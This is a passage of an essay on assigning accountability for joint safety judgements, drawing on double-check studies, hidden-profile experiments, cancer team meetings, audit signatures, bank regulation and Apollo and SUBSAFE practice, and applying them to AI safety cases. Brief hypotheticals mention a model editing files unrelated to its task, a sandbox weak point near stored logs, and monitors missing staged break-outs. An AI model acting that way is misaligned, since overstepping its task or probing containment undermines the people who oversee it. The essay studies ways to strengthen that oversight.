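A second checker can also appear to work normally while her attention slips. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for faults in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards. The robot marked every fault in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups spent about as long on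 each picture, uncovered about as much of it, and said they felt responsible for the task.

The evidence for this difference is shaky. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students may also have learned to trust a robot that had never been wrong, rather than slackened because somebody shared the work. But if the result holds up, a developer can't tell from a reviewer's signature or hours whether the reviewer was paying attention.

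Outside reviewers are often second inspectors too. If a developer gives them a list of its weaknesses, they may examine the listed points and skim the rest. They would avoid this by looking at the evidence before the list. However, in the last quarter of Cymek's image searches, pairs found about as many targets whether or not the second inspector could have seen earlier marks.

The evidence on double checks is mixed. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found nine studies outside healthcare, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Pairs did clearly better in Cymek's later image searches. Companies in hazardous industries still rely on double checks. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, point out that a company may even claim them as a safeguard in its safety case, and that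 people trust them despite the lack of evidence.

Working closely together might not help either. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked collaboratively. Participants were also less accurate when a check required critical analysis than when it only required matching two pieces of information, and reviewing a safety case is nearly all critical analysis. However, independent checking is less helpful when spotting the error requires facts from two people.

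### Facts that only one person knows

In a hidden profile, a group can find the right answer only if its members pool facts that each holds alone. Suppose that in the three-team run, the behaviour specialist knows that the model sometimes edits files unrelated to its task, the containment specialist knows of a weak point in the sandbox, and the monitoring specialist knows that the logs are stored just beyond it. Each fact seems minor to the person who knows it, but together they are a good reason to stop the run.

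Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, and a rival looked better to most of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, although their members together had all the facts.

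Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of the three specialists has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time. All three private facts come up in the same meeting less than 3% of the time, even if nobody is lazy or hiding anything. If three more people join who know only the shared facts, the chance that a shared fact comes up rises to 88%, while the chance for a private fact stays at 30%.

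People also tend to trust a fact more when somebody else can confirm it, which puts facts that only one person knows at a further disadvantage. People often arrive with an opinion too, and Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that they may keep their first choice even after receiving all the facts, because they give more weight to the facts that support it.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that shared more of their private facts made better decisions, but it made no difference whether they talked face to face or through computers.

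This finding counts against the view that a single team of specialists judges best, because it shows that discussion alone isn't enough to bring out facts that only some members know. It doesn't justify keeping specialists apart, since they can't pool what they know if they never meet. It is more useful to ask what leads people to share those facts.

Assigning expert roles publicly seems to help groups share information that only one member has. Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum (1995) had groups of three students discuss a murder mystery, and gave each member extra clues about one suspect. Telling members privately that they would have extra clues had little effect. When the researchers told the whole group who knew more about which suspect, members brought up more of the private clues. When roles are public, everyone knows whom to ask, and the expert realises that nobody else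 will mention her information if she doesn't. Her colleagues also have a reason to believe her when nobody else can confirm what she says.

A multidisciplinary team has an advantage over a group of generalists because its roles identify from the start who knows about each subject. But job titles don't identify which facts matter to the other specialists. The monitoring specialist may know where the logs are without knowing that this matters to the containment specialist, so neither raises it. An owner who understood both fields could ask where the logs are.

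Disagreement also helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about hiring. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even if none of them had the right answer. This is another reason for specialists to record their verdicts on the joint claim before they meet. If they all start the meeting by reporting that their own parts are fine, the team begins with the kind of agreement that makes a hidden profile hard to solve.

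These experiments resemble a safety review more closely than searching for letters does, because the members have to combine evidence and reach a joint verdict. They are easier than a real review in one respect, because the researchers put the relevant facts into short statements on a sheet of paper, whereas a specialist on a real system knows thousands of facts and has to guess which ones her colleagues need. However, she may have weeks to find out, and can run another test if the answer is unclear.

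### When having to explain a decision helps

People who favour an accountable owner expect her to judge better because she knows she will have to explain herself. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that whether accountability improves judgement depends heavily on the kind of explanation people expect to give. People think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. They also need to believe that the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in accuracy and in how the judgement was reached than in a specific outcome.

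The timing of accountability matters because people defend what they have already decided. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people reading the evidence in a murder case normally gave the most weight to what they read first. This bias disappeared among those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained among those who learned this only after reading the evidence. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger later found that people who had already committed themselves to an opinion responded to accountability by thinking of more reasons why they were right.

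A safety case is unusually prone to this problem because its purpose is to argue that a system is safe. If its writers learn only after finishing the draft that someone will question them, they have every reason to add arguments for the conclusion they have already reached. The owner of the safety case should therefore know her role before anyone starts writing.

When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest way to prepare is to agree. A head of research who answers only to a chief executive, and knows that the chief executive wants the run to start on Monday, can satisfy the chief executive by approving it. When he can't predict what his audience will think, he has to consider several kinds of objection. Outside reviewers might therefore be useful even if they find no flaws themselves, as long as the developer can't guess their views.

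People who answer only for the outcome may defend a decision that starts to look bad, or put still more into a failing project, because admitting the problem exposes them to blame. Someone who answers for the process can change her mind and still justify how she made the decision. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people judged better when they had to explain their procedure, but not when they had to answer for the result.

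This makes it harder to answer well one of the questions from the start, about what follows for someone whose judgement was wrong. An owner is accountable for the outcome if she loses her job when a run causes harm, however carefully she reviewed it, or keeps her job after a careless approval because nothing went wrong. If the consequences are meant to improve her thinking beforehand, they should depend on how she reviewed the argument. But people harmed by a run will want more than an assurance that the review was thorough, and a forum that looks only at process may settle for a completed checklist. These experiments measure the quality of people's judgement, so we can't use them to determine what the victims of a bad decision are owed.

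Accountability can worsen people's judgement even under good conditions. Tetlock and Boettger showed in 1989 that accountable people pay more attention to both relevant and irrelevant information, and let the irrelevant information dilute their conclusions. This is a reason to keep safety cases short.

Accountability can also help a group share what its members know. Lotte Scholten, Daan van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007) gave groups a hidden profile and told some of them that they would have to explain how they reached their decision. Those groups made more use of members' private facts and chose the right option more often. An integrated team and a duty to explain may therefore work better together than either does alone, if the whole team expects questions about its reasoning.

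### From students to standing teams

None of these experiments asked people to review a safety argument. When an inspector finds the letter E in an image, nobody disputes that it is there, and Cymek counted a pair as successful if either partner had marked it. But a specialist who finds a weak interface in a safety case still has to persuade her colleagues that it is a flaw and that it is serious enough to delay the run. A team can fail at that stage even if its members have noticed every flaw. Tests with planted flaws could also cover this stage, provided that only one reviewer can see the flaw and the developer records whether the team's final verdict accounts for it.

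Most participants were students who worked with strangers for about an hour and had little to lose. Professionals care more about the result and have reputations to protect, so they may loaf less. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when bystanders knew one another, which is also encouraging. But an engineer who contradicts her manager may risk her next promotion, which is more than the brief embarrassment a student risks by contradicting a stranger. Cymek and colleagues also suggest that the loafing effect may be smaller in the laboratory than at work, because participants assume that somebody is watching them.

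Familiarity can also make checking worse. A reviewer who has worked with an excellent colleague for years has had much the same experience as the students had with the robot, which was right every time until its first error. Reviewers may also encounter serious flaws much more rarely than participants do in any experiment. One image in ten contained a target in Cymek's searches, and earlier research had shown that people miss a larger fraction of targets when targets are rare.

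An hour's work is too short to show how these effects develop over time. In the simulated chemical plant, people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. That decline might level off soon after 48 minutes, or it might become a habit that a standing team keeps for years. Cymek and colleagues called for longer studies to find out whether it continues.

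## Studies of working practice in hospitals and auditing

Hospital specialists make joint judgements every week in teams that last for years, and some of the results, such as deaths and wrong doses, are easy to count. In a cancer team meeting (called a tumour board in the United States), a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist go through a patient's scans and test results and agree on a treatment to recommend. As with a safety case, no single specialist can interpret all the evidence, but somebody has to turn it into one conclusion.

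### Do patients live longer when a team decides?

The best evidence for the meetings comes from Glasgow. *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,722 women who developed breast cancer in the west of Scotland between 1990 and 2000. In October 1995 the Greater Glasgow health board introduced multidisciplinary teams throughout its area, while surgeons in neighbouring areas continued to make treatment decisions alone.

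| Breast cancer survival at five years | Glasgow | Neighbouring areas |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1995 | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| Afterwards | 79.2% | 75.9% |

After adjusting for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis, Kesson and colleagues found that breast cancer mortality was 11% higher in Glasgow than in neighbouring areas before the change and 18% lower afterwards. The comparison with neighbouring areas matters a great deal because treatment was improving everywhere. But nobody assigned patients at random, and the changes in Glasgow went well beyond who attended meetings.

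The health board stopped doctors who operated on only a few patients from treating breast cancer. A specialist surgeon who performed more than 50 operations a year led each team, and all the teams followed guidelines written by the surgeon whose patients had survived longest. Before the reform, five-year survival at the worst Glasgow hospital in the comparison was 36.7%. Afterwards, it was between 78.5% and 80.2% at the five remaining hospitals. Moving patients away from bad hospitals could account for a good part of the gain. Kesson and colleagues concede that the benefit is about as large as earlier research had found for specialist surgeons over non-specialists. However, they doubt that specialisation explains all of it, since many Glasgow women already had a specialist. Two of the co-authors had taken part in the reform, one as the director of public health and the other as the surgeon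 who wrote the guidelines.

In Glasgow, the lead clinicians also had to answer for their teams' results. They met the director of public health regularly to discuss audits of their teams' work, with the aim of reducing departures from the guidelines. These meetings would count as a forum in Bovens's sense. The study is therefore weak evidence about teams in which nobody answers for the outcome, because each Glasgow team had a known leader who went through its figures with an official.

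Results from American veterans' hospitals are less encouraging. For *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care*, Keating, Landrum and colleagues (2013) asked 138 of these hospitals whether they had a tumour board, and linked the answers to the records of patients diagnosed between 2001 and 2004. Three quarters of the hospitals had one. Hospitals with and without boards differed on seven of 27 measures of treatment and survival, and some of the differences favoured hospitals without a board. One or two differences would be expected by chance among 27 measures, and after correction for this only one remained, in the treatment of one kind of lung cancer. The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care* gives three-year survival from colon cancer as 57.5% at hospitals with no board, 58.2% at those with a general board and 60.2% at those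 with a specialised one. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

This study's main weakness is that it measured only whether a board existed. A hospital counted as having one even if half the specialists stayed away or the board never discussed a given patient. Douglas Blayney, who wrote an editorial about the study, asked whether doctors had acted on the boards' recommendations (Seaman, 2012, *Tumor boards may add little to VA cancer care*). A later study of veterans with liver cancer looked at whether a board had managed each patient's care. The Hospitalist reported that patients whose care a board had managed were about 13% less likely to die within five years.

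Comparing individual patients has a different problem, because doctors don't choose at random whom to discuss. Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues (2026), in *Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients*, studied 7,813 Swedes with stomach cancer. Patients whom a team discussed lived for a median of 12.0 months and the others for 5.9, but the others were older and sicker. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the apparent benefit to an 11% lower death rate. That figure fell to 8% when the researchers left out patients who died within 17 days of diagnosis, many of whom didn't live long enough to be discussed.

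They also adjusted for the treatment that doctors recommended. If meetings help mainly by choosing better treatments, this adjustment would hide most of the benefit, so the remaining 8% or 11% needs another explanation. Perhaps hospitals carry out a team's plan more promptly. Or doctors may leave patients out of meetings who are frail in ways the register doesn't record, in which case the meetings did nothing for survival.

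I don't expect a developer to gain much by putting its specialists in a room together and changing nothing else, which is roughly what the veterans' hospitals may have done.

### Who speaks, and who follows the advice

Observers of cancer meetings find that some members hardly take part. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies, including one in which surgeons did 47% of the talking and nurses and coordinators did between 1% and 4% each. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* analysed how teams reached decisions in 24 cases. The breast cancer team's radiologist and pathologist joined many of the discussions, but the surgeon made the decision in all of the team's eight cases, either alone or with the oncologist.

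A surgeon may be the right person to decide on surgery, but quieter members of the team can know things that would change her mind. *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* describes a case in which the radiologist and pathologist had reported a harmless abscess and the surgeons were content. After a nurse asked a question, the team talked for another three minutes and decided to review the case. This is only one incident, but it shows how easily the meeting could have ended without that discussion.

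Nurses are often well placed to know what a patient wants and can tolerate, but the meetings tend to neglect both. In one study that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed, teams heard about the patient's other illnesses in only half of the cases. These facts come up later, when somebody has to carry out the plan. *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice* (Vinod, Wellege and colleagues, 2021) traced what happened to 771 patients after meetings at an Australian hospital. Doctors carried out the whole recommendation for 79%, part of it for 13% and none for 8%.

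Of the 60 patients in that last group, 17 did not receive the recommended treatment because they or their guardians had decided against it. For 22 of them, more than a third, the records either didn't document whether anyone had followed the advice or gave no reason for not following it. The treating doctor had decided otherwise in six cases, less than 1% of the 771. Audits like this one depend on old records, and a year's follow-up can't establish whether the patients whose doctors didn't follow the advice did worse. Schweiger and colleagues report that doctors at other hospitals follow between 64% and 96% of recommendations. *The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies* found rates of 90% to 100%, and illness and patients' wishes explained most of the exceptions there too.

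Doctors may follow a team because its advice is good or because going against it is unpleasant. In interviews for *Multidisciplinary team meetings in Hematology*, blood specialists said it was "really exceptional" for the treating doctor to reject the meeting's conclusion, and these cases involved conflict and tense relationships. They also listed shared responsibility among the benefits of the meetings. Sharing a hard decision can make it more bearable and perhaps better, but members would also feel that others shared the responsibility if it had become diffuse.

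### Who answers for a group recommendation

Medical law deals mostly with individuals. In *The Lancet Oncology* in 2006, the Australian doctors Mark Sidhom and Michael Poulsen argued that if a team's recommendation harms a patient, a doctor who took part in the meeting can be individually accountable for the part of the decision within her own expertise. *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?* recounts that they didn't regard these meetings as a democracy, so a majority vote doesn't remove her accountability. That article urges members to speak up wherever their expertise is relevant, and to say so when they have too little information to form an opinion.

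Gardner (2023), in *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams*, quotes an even stricter view, that everyone present at least acquiesces in the decision unless they openly dissent. A radiologist who doubts the plan but says nothing would share responsibility for it. This would add the penalty for silence that is needed to get people to speak in the volunteer's dilemma. But the penalty can only influence a radiologist who thinks a lawsuit is likely, and Gardner notes that cancer teams don't yet feature prominently in litigation. Much of this is lawyers' and doctors' opinion about what courts would do.

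Group decisions can also help doctors defend themselves. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer*, a study of legal claims, refers to "the collective protection of a group decision", which is weaker if a core member of the team is absent. Even with a group decision, the operating surgeon must obtain the patient's informed consent. Formally, the team advises and the treating doctor remains answerable, much as a safety case team might advise an accountable owner. Doctors rarely overrule their teams, which suggests that such an owner would usually ratify the team's decision.

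Knowing who agreed to what would help. Some of the researchers in Schweiger and colleagues' review recommend that teams document disagreements, and a safety case team could do the same with little extra work. Its minutes could record whether a monitoring specialist endorsed the joint claim or vouched only for the monitoring.

### The second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and ask whether 5 ml is right. Having heard that number, the second nurse is less likely to notice if the first misread the prescription. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed check doesn't establish that anyone checked independently or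 gave it much thought.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues examined this most directly in "Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors" (2021). Observers followed 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
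| Made a primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Made an incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where the rules required a check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. Few doses lacked a full check, so the data would also fit a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The nurses made only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether such checks work. The data do show that a hospital can require a double check thousands of times and almost never get an independent one.

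Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when no rule required it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses. A nurse who asks for help may have a real doubt and explain it, so her colleague checks properly. Or careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. Westbrook and colleagues observed ordinary work at a single hospital and did not assign nurses to check or not, so either explanation could be right.

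*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. A second nurse would therefore have to check nearly 1,200 doses to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that this mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies hadn't recorded whether the checks were independent.

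Simulations show how an error gets past two people. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 mistakes in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff did a practice task with a seven-item double check, and the typical participant completed one item. People may be less careful when there is no real patient to harm, although being watched should make them more careful.

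Two signatures per dose give a hospital a good record of who was present, and two signatures on a section of a safety case would give a developer the same. To find out whether the second engineer did her own analysis, the developer would need to see an answer she recorded before reading the first engineer's.

### A partner's name on the accounts

Auditing has provided a test of what happens when one member of a team signs in her own name. An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Dozens of people may do the work under a lead partner, and firms in many countries used to sign only in the firm's name. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires the lead partner to sign in her own name, on the firm's behalf. Under the Act, signing exposes her to no additional civil liability, so any effect on her work would have to come from something else, such as her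 reputation.

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs that managers have made the accounts look better than they should. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in, partly because accountants have to estimate things like bad debts. Researchers call the part of this difference that a statistical model can't explain "abnormal accruals", and treat it as a hint of manipulation. The measure is rough because an unusual company can have abnormal accruals for honest reasons.

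In "Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature" (2013), Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared companies' accounts from before and after the British rule took effect. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies only just reached an earnings target, and auditors expressed reservations about the accounts more often. Audit fees also rose, which could mean that partners did more work or that they charged more for signing. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had many other reasons to be cautious, and it is difficult to remove that influence completely.

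In 2017 the United States began requiring audit firms to name the partner in charge of each audit. Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and two colleagues found little evidence in "What's in a Name?" (2019) that the rule had changed the quality or price of audits. They compared changes at companies affected by the rule with changes at other companies over the same period, which makes it harder to mistake a general trend for an effect of the rule. Li worked on both papers, so their disagreement is unlikely to reflect a rivalry between groups of researchers. But the American study covers only the rule's first years, and investors might take longer to learn which partners to distrust.

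A British partner signs the audit opinion personally, whereas in the United States the firm still signs and names the partner on a separate form, which it can file weeks after the report. American partners also already faced inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator that introduced the form, so publishing their names may have added little pressure. The Netherlands introduced personal signatures too, but a 2014 study by Allen Blay and colleagues found no clear improvement in audits there. I therefore give the crisis more weight than the signature in explaining the British result.

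Each audit already had an owner before these rules. The audit firm, the client and the regulator knew who the lead partner was, and the rules mostly made the name public. Appointing an owner for a claim that nobody had owned, like the joint claim in the three-team run, would be a much bigger change, and the audit studies don't rule out a bigger effect.

### One manager for each part of a bank

British banking regulators did try to assign responsibilities that nobody had clearly held. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, two of the excuses that Thompson examined. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to remove these excuses in advance.

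Regulators must approve a person before she takes a senior role at a bank. The bank gives the regulators a statement of her responsibilities and a map of how responsibilities fit together across the bank. The regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that the bank must allocate to named senior managers. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can sanction her if she failed to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably take. The original legislation would have required her to prove that she had taken them, but the government dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that she didn't. A manager who took reasonable steps can't be sanctioned under this rule even if things went badly, so she is accountable for her process. In the laboratory, this kind of accountability led to better judgements than accountability for the outcome.

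The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published an evaluation of the regime in December 2020. Most of the firms and managers it consulted thought that the regime had clarified responsibilities and improved behaviour. This is mildly encouraging, but the regulator was assessing its own policy by asking people it supervises, who had reasons to answer favourably. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime, and it didn't measure whether banks made fewer bad decisions.

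Regulators have seldom fined individuals. The two best-known fines of the first seven years were against Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, and Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. Staley paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which was his own misconduct and had little to do with overseeing a team.

Abarca's case is closer to a safety case. In April 2018, TSB moved more than five million customers to a new computer platform that its sister company Sabis had built and would run. Many customers couldn't get into their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis properly. He had relied on Sabis's assurances that it was ready without making sure TSB checked them enough. The regime had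 put one person in charge of this interface between the companies, so the regulator knew whom to question. But the penalty came five years after the failure, and the prospect of it hadn't led him to press Sabis hard enough beforehand.

A small number of fines is consistent with a regime that works because managers do what is needed to avoid a penalty, and equally with one that managers have learned not to fear. Only evidence about the work itself, such as whether managers now ask more questions before a launch like TSB's, could show which is true, but the evaluation relied on people's reports about the work.

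I think naming a person reliably improves the record. It sometimes changes who takes the blame, though slowly and in few cases, and there is only weak evidence that it improves the work. The largest improvement in any of these studies came in Glasgow, where an official regularly went through the survival figures with each team's leader. We can't tell how much those conversations contributed, but a developer could copy them more easily than the closure of bad hospitals. It would need a substitute for the survival figures, since the harm its safety cases are meant to prevent may never have happened. The owner of a training run could instead explain each month how many staged break-outs the monitors missed and which of the team's assumptions turned out to be wrong.

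## How engineering organisations assigned the decision about the whole system

Audits and cancer teams usually had a leader already, and reformers made the leader's role more visible. Missile builders in the 1950s had a harder problem because no engineering profession covered the whole machine. Johnson explains in *The Secret of Apollo* that a rocket engine shakes the vehicle at many frequencies and breaks both structural joints and electrical connections, so neither a structural engineer nor an electrical engineer could solve the problem alone. Many other failures began where two groups' parts met, and some had simple causes. For example, when German and Italian engineers first joined their sections of the European rocket Europa, the connecting rings had different diameters.

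Systems engineering makes someone responsible for these interfaces and for the behaviour of the whole vehicle, but nobody on the Europa rocket had the power to do that job. Different countries built the three stages under ELDO, whose secretariat could neither place contracts nor direct the technical work. Nobody at ELDO could refuse a national stage, and the member governments kept data from one another to protect their own industries. Officials recognised the "interface problem" within a year and set up a group to integrate the rocket, but every flight with multiple stages failed, all but one because of interfaces. The governments eventually dissolved ELDO, which thus bore the consequences of failures it had never had the power to prevent.

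### A captain for the missile team

The US Air Force began with a similar division of labour. Its aircraft engineers worked in specialist divisions at Wright Field in Ohio. As late as 1950, a typical project office had fewer than ten members and borrowed its experts from those divisions. One colonel thought that even an experienced engineer needed six months to a year there to learn how to coordinate with the other offices.

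In 1951 the Air Force moved authority to the project offices. General Donald Putt told the specialists that "somebody has to be captain of the team" and decide what to compromise. He added that once they had put all the facts before the project office, "your responsibility ceases".

Putt's rule makes the captain answerable for the joint claim, but it gives the specialists too little responsibility. A specialist who thinks the captain has misunderstood her facts has no duty to object, though Thompson would hardly accept that as an excuse for staying silent. The rule also assumes that she knows which of her facts matter to the other specialists, and the hidden-profile experiments give good reason to doubt that.

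Under its October 1951 regulation, the Air Force had two officers lead each project in turn. An officer from the development command led at first, and an officer from the command that bought and maintained aircraft took over once the Air Force had decided to produce in quantity. Neither had authority over the other, so a dispute between them could go all the way to headquarters.

For Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, General Bernard Schriever hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, in 1954 to oversee the engineering of the whole system. Convair built the airframe, and other firms built the engines and guidance. Ramo-Wooldridge wrote specifications, checked the contractors' designs against one another and gave them technical direction. Its contract barred it from making hardware for the missile so that it would not judge its own products. Schriever's officers kept the power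 to approve designs and spend money.

Schriever could therefore say no, and he had to explain the results to the Air Force and Congress, but he depended on Ramo-Wooldridge to know when to refuse. The company's independence also led competitors to complain that it was learning their secrets and might later use them to win contracts, and in 1960 the Air Force moved much of the work to a new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation.

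The early missiles were unreliable even with an engineer for the whole system. Johnson writes that they were failing more than half the time when Congress began asking questions in 1959. He attributes the later improvement to stricter testing, inspection and control of design changes, which suggests that the systems engineer needed procedures as well as an overview.

### Apollo's boards and signatures

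NASA considered a similar role for General Electric on the Apollo Moon programme. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration*, NASA's field centres and the companies building the rocket stages resisted, and General Electric became a management consultant and data processor instead. NASA relied on a review board to help integrate the programme.

Committees with members from each organisation worked out the interfaces and recorded them in interface control documents, which specify details such as the size of a connecting ring or the voltage at a plug. Such a document would have revealed the mismatch between Europa's rings. These documents are less useful when engineers don't yet know that two parts affect each other, as with vibration.

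From 1963, managers with Air Force experience added configuration management at NASA. Once NASA approved a design, nobody could change it without permission from a change-control board. Anyone proposing a change had to submit its cost, its effect on the schedule and the technical data. This was meant to make engineers consider what else a change would affect before they made it.

These controls did not prevent the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. Afterwards NASA moved Joseph Shea, the manager of the spacecraft programme, to a job in Washington, and he soon left the agency. George Low succeeded him. Low recalls in American Spacecraft's *The Spaceships* that the control tower called his plane back just before take-off. Everybody in NASA's hierarchy between him and the President soon arrived at the terminal to offer him the job, which must have made clear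 to him whom he would answer to.

Low set up a change-control board that by his count considered 1,697 changes in about two years and approved 1,341 of them. Its members came from hardware development, flight operations, the flight crews, safety, medicine and science. According to NASA, they reviewed even a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's pen in full technical detail. Low decided without a vote. He heard the arguments, usually made his decision on the spot, and explained it in front of the people who liked it least.

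This arrangement combined an integrated team with an owner, and it avoided the voting paradoxes because Low alone made the decision. He could overrule specialists who knew more than he did, but he had to do it in front of them, so they could correct him if he misunderstood their field.

Specialist boards could question Low but not block him. American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade* describes how the board that reviewed materials after the fire asked him why he had accepted a particular cable. Low replied that the top Apollo managers had made the decision and that the materials board could only recommend. He then had his own board assess all such deviations and sent them to Samuel Phillips, the programme director in Washington, for final review.

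Before a launch, managers signed certificates that each stage and spacecraft was fit to fly, and the senior managers of the centres and contractors met for a flight readiness review. A manager could refuse to sign, and the signatures recorded who had vouched for what. But a readiness review's value depends on what people are willing to say in it, and NASA also held one before it lost the shuttle *Challenger*.

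### Rickover's single responsible person

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than three decades, until 1982, and had little patience with committees. The American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* quotes his 1961 testimony to Congress that responsibility can only "reside and inhere in a single individual". In the speech *Doing a Job*, he argued that nobody has really been responsible unless one can identify the responsible individual when something goes wrong.

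Rickover also said that nobody involved in a job can shed responsibility for completing it, and that a person who delegates responsibility still has all of it. So he didn't mean to excuse everyone except the boss, though his earlier statement would do that if taken literally. He therefore disagreed with Putt about specialists. On Rickover's view, the engineer who reports a fault to the project office and sees it ignored is still responsible for what happens next.

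Rickover also stayed long enough to answer for his own decisions. He was still in charge when reactors he had approved in the 1950s were growing old. A programme manager who leaves after three years may never have to explain a flaw that appears in the tenth.

It is harder to say who could have stopped Rickover, because he held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and neither fully controlled him. Schratz (1983), in *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality*, argues that his power came from Congress, where he appeared as an individual rather than as a Navy official and told members what they wanted to hear. If Schratz is right, Rickover answered mainly to a friendly audience, and the laboratory research on accountability suggests that people think less critically when they know what their audience wants.

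The programme outlasted Rickover, however. An executive order in 1982 fixed the director's responsibilities and gave the post an eight-year term. In his 2003 testimony to Congress, *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the director at the time credited a culture of safety with 55 years of success. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if the record did hold up for two decades after Rickover left, Rickover's personality can't fully explain it.

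Rickover's authority was also limited to the reactor plant. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard.

### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan told Congress what it believes happened (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). A brazed pipe joint failed and the engine room flooded. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by using compressed air to empty the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes. Different specialists were responsible for the joint, the electrical equipment, the reactor and the air system, so having one man in charge of the reactor did not help when the failure began in the piping.

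The shipyard had also found a warning sign during *Thresher*'s last maintenance period. It tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints with ultrasound, as long as the testing didn't delay the ship, and 14 per cent were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints would have been substandard.

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. The programme deliberately covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. By 2003 it divided authority among three offices that were organisationally independent of each other.

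| Office | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule and performance, and compliance with the safety requirements |
| Technical authority | The technical standards, and any exceptions to them |
| Submarine safety office | Managing SUBSAFE, and auditing whether everyone complies |

After a submarine's construction or major overhaul, the programme manager collects the evidence for certification, including test records signed by workers. Without this evidence, the submarine cannot be certified, however well the work was done. The manager then presents the package to a senior certifying official and attests that the submarine's condition is satisfactory. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and the certifying official must discuss any dissent before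 approving. A second review follows sea trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions.

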